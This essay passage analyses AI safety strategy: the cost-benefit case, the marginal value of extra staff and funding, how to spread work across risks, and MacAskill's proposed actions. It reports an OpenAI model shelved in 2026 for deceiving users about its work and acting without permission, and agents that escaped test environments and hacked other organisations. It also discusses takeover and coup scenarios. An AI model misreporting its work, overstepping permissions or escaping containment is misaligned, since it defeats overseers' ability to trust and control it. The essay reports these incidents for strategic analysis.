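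Shulman and Thornley give a political reason for basing policy on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead of longtermism. They argue that voters would never accept the sacrifices longtermism could require, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They think voters would accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and they expect it to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

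This reply works better for some specific arguments than for others. A violent AI takeover, a war and an engineered plague would all kill people alive today, so anyone who finds one of these disasters likely enough can drop longtermism and keep most of the practical conclusion. An AI-enabled coup also threatens living people, but much of the harm would be to their freedom, which a calculation based on deaths leaves out. The reply works less well for arguments about gradual loss of control or the rules for settling space, because most of the people affected would live much later.

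Some precautions also look worse if we count only people alive today. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean 6 million more deaths. To offset them, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people by at least 0.075 percentage points. This loss would barely affect a longtermist's assessment of the delay, but someone who cares only about people alive today has to take it seriously.

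The general argument concludes that shaping AI is one of the best ways to improve the long-term future, so it cannot use a reply that leaves the long-term future out. Someone could change that conclusion into a claim about the next few decades, but "AI will transform the world" would still not supply the numbers that a cost-benefit analysis needs: how many people might die, how likely that is, and how much a given precaution would reduce the risk. Those numbers have to come from an account of what might go wrong.

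## What can be done, and which argument says what to do?

People who know which AI disaster they want to prevent still have to find work that helps prevent it. They need a way to influence how companies develop AI, and that influence has to change something that matters in the long run. How much good a newcomer can do also depends on how much one more person or dollar adds to existing work.

These conditions are easy to confuse because evidence of influence is visible. A campaign may persuade a company to delay a product by three months but make no difference ten years later. Research that would matter a great deal may already have all the money it can use.

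### Who has influenced AI companies?

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within weeks. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but also more deceptive. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

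The decision was probably expensive for OpenAI, because it came a day before the company's annual conference for software developers, whose business it competes for with Anthropic. A sceptic could still call it ordinary quality control, since a model that misreports its own work is a bad product. Calling for a slowdown is less expensive than shelving a model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called earlier that month for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed.

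Governments have gained influence too. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts the new powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over the most advanced AI. The Commission can demand documents, order independent evaluations that include access to source code, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (TNW, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

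The Commission has barely used these powers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, after their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Until then, it had only asked the companies for information. In the United States, Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would regulate the most capable models.

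Donors outside OpenAI and the Commission have also had some influence. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Redwood Research about $36.6 million. The following summer, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, was one of three people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI's offices. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* calls their work the closest thing to an independent audit of the worst incident at a leading AI company. The grant made Redwood available, but OpenAI still decided whom to invite and what to show them.

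So people can influence AI development, and they could do so within months in 2026. Garfinkel's Englishman in 1780 had nothing comparable.

### Does the influence reach the long run?

After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI turned to future models that it expected to be more capable, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The direct effect of the decision therefore lasted less than two months. It will matter in the long run only if it had some other effect. For example, OpenAI's researchers may have discovered why the model had become more deceptive, which may help them avoid the same problem when they train a later system capable of taking over. But if they only adjusted the next model until it passed the tests, the long-run effect could be close to zero.

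Release may also be the wrong stage to intervene. Mint reports that many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release. A company can use a model for its own research without releasing it, and Carlsmith's argument about takeover applies to such models too.

European law has a similar gap. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think it does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Waiting until then may be adequate for harm that a company can repair and pay for, but it is much less adequate if people cannot recapture the system.

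Whether a law helps therefore depends on which outcome it needs to prevent. Rules about releases make good sense if the worry is that customers will use a model to design a plague, since customers cannot misuse a model they cannot get. They do less about an executive who gives an unreleased model a secret loyalty, and a fine of 3% of turnover would hardly deter someone who expected to control the government. The general argument doesn't establish which of these dangers matters, so it cannot show that the Commission's new powers will help in the long run.

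Some opportunities to influence AI are also temporary. *Strategic implications of AI scenarios*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses on reducing suffering, argues that people can mainly hope to shape the first kind of advanced AI directly. After that, AI systems will drive events, and people today can neither predict nor easily influence what follows. If the first kind resembles an economy, with many systems and no single agent in charge, even that will be hard to shape through technical work, as industrialisation was.

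MacAskill gives a more immediate example. AI researchers can currently influence companies by choosing where to work, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

Influence today is a poor guide to influence on the long run, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of persuading a company to adopt a new safety test, but the test has only a 1% chance of still being useful when someone builds a system capable of takeover. The campaign then has a 0.3% chance of mattering. Suppose a research project has only a 5% chance of success, but a 20% chance of being useful at that point if it succeeds. Its chance of mattering is 1%, more than three times the campaign's.

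### How much does one more person or dollar add?

The field of AI safety and governance is much larger than it was in 2018, when Garfinkel estimated that fewer than a hundred people worked in it with the very long term in mind. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The same author counted 400 in 2022.

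These figures are rough because the author guessed the number for each organisation after looking at websites, LinkedIn pages and publications. A commenter noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current count might also be too low by 50–100%. But the count also includes 50 people at the European AI Office and others who may have little interest in the distant future, and Garfinkel would not have counted them.

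More people usually means that each additional one adds less, because the first to arrive take the best opportunities. One common way to model this is to assume that every doubling of the workforce adds the same amount of value. One more person then adds an amount proportional to

1 / n,

where n is the number of people already working. On this assumption, someone who joined a field of 1,100 in 2025 added about one-eleventh as much as someone who joined a field of 100 in 2018, if nothing else had changed.

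But there are now better systems to experiment on and a shorter deadline, and both could make a person's work more valuable. That value would have to rise elevenfold to cancel out the growth of the field.

Safety work may also be falling behind the research it is meant to keep up with. The analysis found that technical safety staff had grown by 21% a year, while another commenter estimated that staff who make AI more capable had grown by 30–40%. If capabilities staff grew by 35% a year and safety staff by 21%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by about 42% in five years. However, the 21% figure is based on the assumption that every organisation has always been as large as it is now, which exaggerates the field's past size and so probably understates its growth.

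Funding has recently grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion between them in 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. (Both totals leave out some money and count some of it twice.)

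This makes an extra dollar less valuable than before, and probably less valuable than an extra person with the right skills. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by one of its employees, claims that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

That figure overstates how much good the grantmaker would do, because some of the money would be spent anyway. Suppose a new grantmaker directs $30 million to good projects, and the same money would otherwise have gone to projects four-fifths as good. The grantmaker then adds as much value as an extra $6 million spent on the better projects. That is still a lot for a year's work, and it could be higher if the money would otherwise have sat unused while AI advanced.

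This funding may not last. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. TNW observes that a fall in the value of AI companies would then also shrink the budgets of the people who check on them.

Extra money does the least good on problems that companies will solve anyway. CLR expects businesses to spend heavily on safety as failures become more costly, because customers or regulators will insist on it. OpenAI has a strong commercial reason to stop its models from misreporting their work, since users notice and complain. It has much less commercial reason to ensure that a future model would refuse to help OpenAI's own leaders seize power. Both count as shaping AI under the general argument, but outside money is likely to make more difference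 to the second.

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit analysis gives a rough idea of how much the spending needs to achieve. On their assumptions, lowering the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $517 billion to living Americans. If benefits are proportional to the reduction in risk, the $1.85 billion that funders expect to give in 2026 would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by

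0.1 × 1.85 / 517 ≈ 0.00036 percentage points,

or about one in 280,000.

That is a low bar, and it leaves out everyone outside the United States. But the calculation shows only what the spending would have to achieve, and nobody has measured what it does. It also covers the whole $1.85 billion, so the next million dollars could fall short even if the total is easily worth spending. And a longtermist needs the work to be better than the alternatives, not just worth its cost.

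### Alice and Bob

A commenter on Clarke's post agreed that the general argument is the most likely to be correct but said it is very little help in working out how to solve the problem. The commenter used climate change as an analogy. "The climate is messed up, probably due to human activity" is very likely to be true, but people can't work out a remedy from it. If they know that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth, they can emit less, remove gases from the air or look for another way to cool the planet. The commenter would therefore teach specific arguments to people who might work on the problem.

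Clarke replied that this depends on the audience. Most people who come across introductory material haven't yet decided whether AI deserves their attention, so they should see the best reason to think it does. If they hear about one particular disaster too early and find it implausible, they may dismiss the whole subject. Clarke suggested separating "why should I care?" from "if I do care, what should I do?".

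The commenter answered with a story in which Alice, an AI safety researcher, tells Bob that artificial general intelligence may well arrive within a century and will have a huge impact. Bob agrees, and says it had better not discriminate against people of colour or start an arms race that makes wars far more devastating. Alice is delighted. When Bob asks what he can do, she tells him to make sure that AI systems do not pursue unintended goals, and sets him to work on learning from human feedback.

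According to the commenter, Alice has tricked Bob. Discrimination and war were the dangers that convinced him, so by his own reasoning he should perhaps campaign against military AI. Alice recruited him with the easily accepted claim that AI will matter enormously, but only a much more disputed claim could justify the job she recruited him for. Separating motivation from action does not solve this if the motivation and the action concern different problems.

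Clarke agreed that someone convinced by a particular worry should work on that worry, not on whatever other people say needs doing. But Clarke had in mind an argument like Karnofsky's, which is too general to imply any particular action. Someone convinced by such an argument would have to think hard about what might go wrong and how to prevent it. The commenter agreed, and had said at the start that a general argument can motivate people to look for specific ones.

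So they ended up closer than they began, and the solution they agreed on is sensible as long as Bob thinks for himself. That may be difficult, because the jobs available in the field will reflect the threats that employers and funders already take seriously. The 2025 count listed only one organisation under "lock-in risk research", with two workers, although most of the general argument depends on lock-in. Bob could start with an open mind and be studying misalignment within a month because the vacancies are in that area.

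Bob might still be right to take Alice's job. Perhaps he has a talent for machine learning and none for campaigning, or the field badly needs people with his skills. But Alice did not give him any reasons like these, which he could examine and reject.

### Does a general case favour a broader portfolio?

Clarke also argued that people should spread their work over more kinds of project if the strongest arguments for shaping AI are very general than if they point to one class of threats. Whether this is right depends on how quickly returns diminish and how important each threat is.

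Suppose 100 researchers can work on four problems: misaligned AI, AI-enabled coups, war, and gradual loss of control. If x people work on a problem of importance w, they do

w × √x

units of good. The square root means that quadrupling the number of people on a problem only doubles what they achieve. The table compares three ways to divide the researchers. In the first column of results, all four problems have an importance of 1. In the second, misalignment has an importance of 1 and the others 0.2 each.

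| How the researchers divide | Good done if all four problems matter equally | Good done if misalignment matters five times as much as each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 on misalignment | 10 | 10 |
| 25 on each problem | 20 | 8 |
| 88 on misalignment, 4 on each of the others | 15.4 | 10.6 |

If the four problems matter equally, spreading the researchers evenly does twice as much good as putting them all on one problem. If misalignment matters five times as much as each of the others, putting them all on misalignment does more good than spreading them evenly, and the best division puts only a few on the other problems. So Clarke is right in this example, provided that a general case means the four problems are about equally important.

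However, the general argument alone does not support a broad portfolio, because it neither lists the problems nor estimates how much each one matters. The similar medians in Clarke's own survey do support one, but they are for five specific scenarios. Someone who knew only that AI would transform the world could not have filled in the table.

The case for a broad portfolio also depends heavily on the other assumption, that returns diminish. If every researcher on a problem did as much good as the last, spreading researchers across equally important problems would gain nothing. Some projects also need a minimum number of people. If it takes 60 researchers to develop a way of verifying an AI treaty, a broad portfolio that assigns only 25 to the project may waste their time.

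Individuals also have to consider what others are working on. Suppose 97 people already work on misalignment and one person works on each of the other problems. With the importance figures from the second column, the next person would add about 0.05 units by joining the 97, and about 0.08 by joining one of the others. CLR likewise argues from comparative advantage that people should ask what a whole movement is missing, instead of all picking the most important problem. Someone persuaded entirely by the argument about misalignment might therefore do more good by working to prevent coups, so Clarke's rule that people should work on whichever problem convinced them needs an exception for crowded problems.

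Someone who has decided to focus on misalignment still has to choose what kind of work to do. CLR argues that technical research looks best if controlling AI is the central problem, if other people will not do the research anyway, and if researchers have a clear idea of what advanced AI will look like. CLR expected gradual progress over a long period and was therefore mildly sceptical about technical work. Progress has since been faster than CLR expected, and researchers can now study the kind of system they are worried about. Both changes favour technical work, though the arrival of so much money counts against it.

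### MacAskill's list

The best test of the portfolio claim is a list of actions drawn up by someone with a broad view. MacAskill gives one in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which asks how people could improve the long-run future if humanity survives. He warns that he has not vetted the ideas deeply and expects many to be misguided or even harmful. He offers the list as evidence that there is plenty to do, and says the next step will often be more research.

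These are some of the actions, with the problem that each is meant to prevent:

| Action | Problem |
|---|---|
| Require AI to obey the law, and buy military AI from several suppliers | A small group uses loyal AI systems to seize power |
| Give new laws and institutions an expiry date | AI enforces a mistaken decision indefinitely |
| Restrict claims to resources in space | One country or company outgrows all the others, or keeps whatever it grabs first |
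| Work out what rights AI systems should have | Society mistreats digital minds, which may come to outnumber humans |
| Give AI good values as well as a willingness to accept correction | AI gives leaders self-serving advice, or takes over and builds something worthless |
| Slow down the period in which AI rapidly improves itself | People have to make many decisions at once, with too little time |
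| Build AI tools for forecasting, fact-checking and advice | Leaders make avoidable mistakes about any of the above |

The list is far broader than one based only on misaligned AI would be, as Clarke predicted. But almost every action on it addresses a particular problem. The proposal to restrict claims to asteroids, for example, comes from a specific argument about solar energy rather than from the general view that AI will be transformative. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever first captures much of it could overwhelm everyone else economically without using force.

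Some of the actions are modest. MacAskill, for example, suggests adding a clause to new space laws that would make any claim to resources beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks the clause could be accepted without much resistance because hardly anyone expects such claims soon. Influencing the law this way would take little effort, but it is doubtful whether the clause would bind a country that already had superintelligent AI and wanted the resources.

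Expiry dates have better precedent. Governments set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped to persuade countries other than the United States to join. An expiry date also lets people act without claiming to know what the right rules are. But it only postpones the decision, and whoever has become most powerful by the time the agreement runs out will have the most say.

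The actions can also conflict. To stop autocracies from dominating the world, MacAskill suggests that democracies might speed up their own AI development, but he also wants to slow down how quickly AI improves itself. He reconciles the two by suggesting that a country with a secure lead could slow down at the crucial moment. That may work, but a rival who sees only the acceleration has a reason to accelerate too. Similarly, giving AI systems rights might protect them and reduce their incentive to rebel, but MacAskill acknowledges that giving them too many too early could make it easier for them to take control.

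A person who accepts only the general argument cannot settle these conflicts. Someone who thinks an autocracy would be worse and more likely than an AI takeover may favour speeding up, while someone who thinks the reverse will want to slow down. Funding both approaches would pay two groups to undo each other's work, a possibility the square-root example left out.

The general argument fits best with actions that would help with many problems at once, such as giving leaders better advice or choosing better leaders. MacAskill supports such actions with an example. Suppose the future goes well only if humanity gets three separate decisions right, and each has a 50% chance. If different people make them independently, the chance of getting all three right is 12.5%. If one person makes all three and is equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong, the chance is 50%. Even a somewhat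 worse decision-maker, with a 40% chance of getting everything right, would be a large improvement on 12.5%.

This seems to recommend putting responsible people in charge, and CLR gives advice close to this in suggesting that people who are unsure how AI will develop build expertise and gain influence among AI researchers. But every faction thinks its own members are the responsible ones, and concentrating decisions in a few hands is the danger described in the argument about coups. MacAskill knows this, and recommends being cautious and sceptical about one's own motives and favouring systems that share power widely. Sharing power gives up some of the benefit of having one good person make every decision, so people still need some idea of whether a bad ruler is more dangerous than several good but uncoordinated ones.
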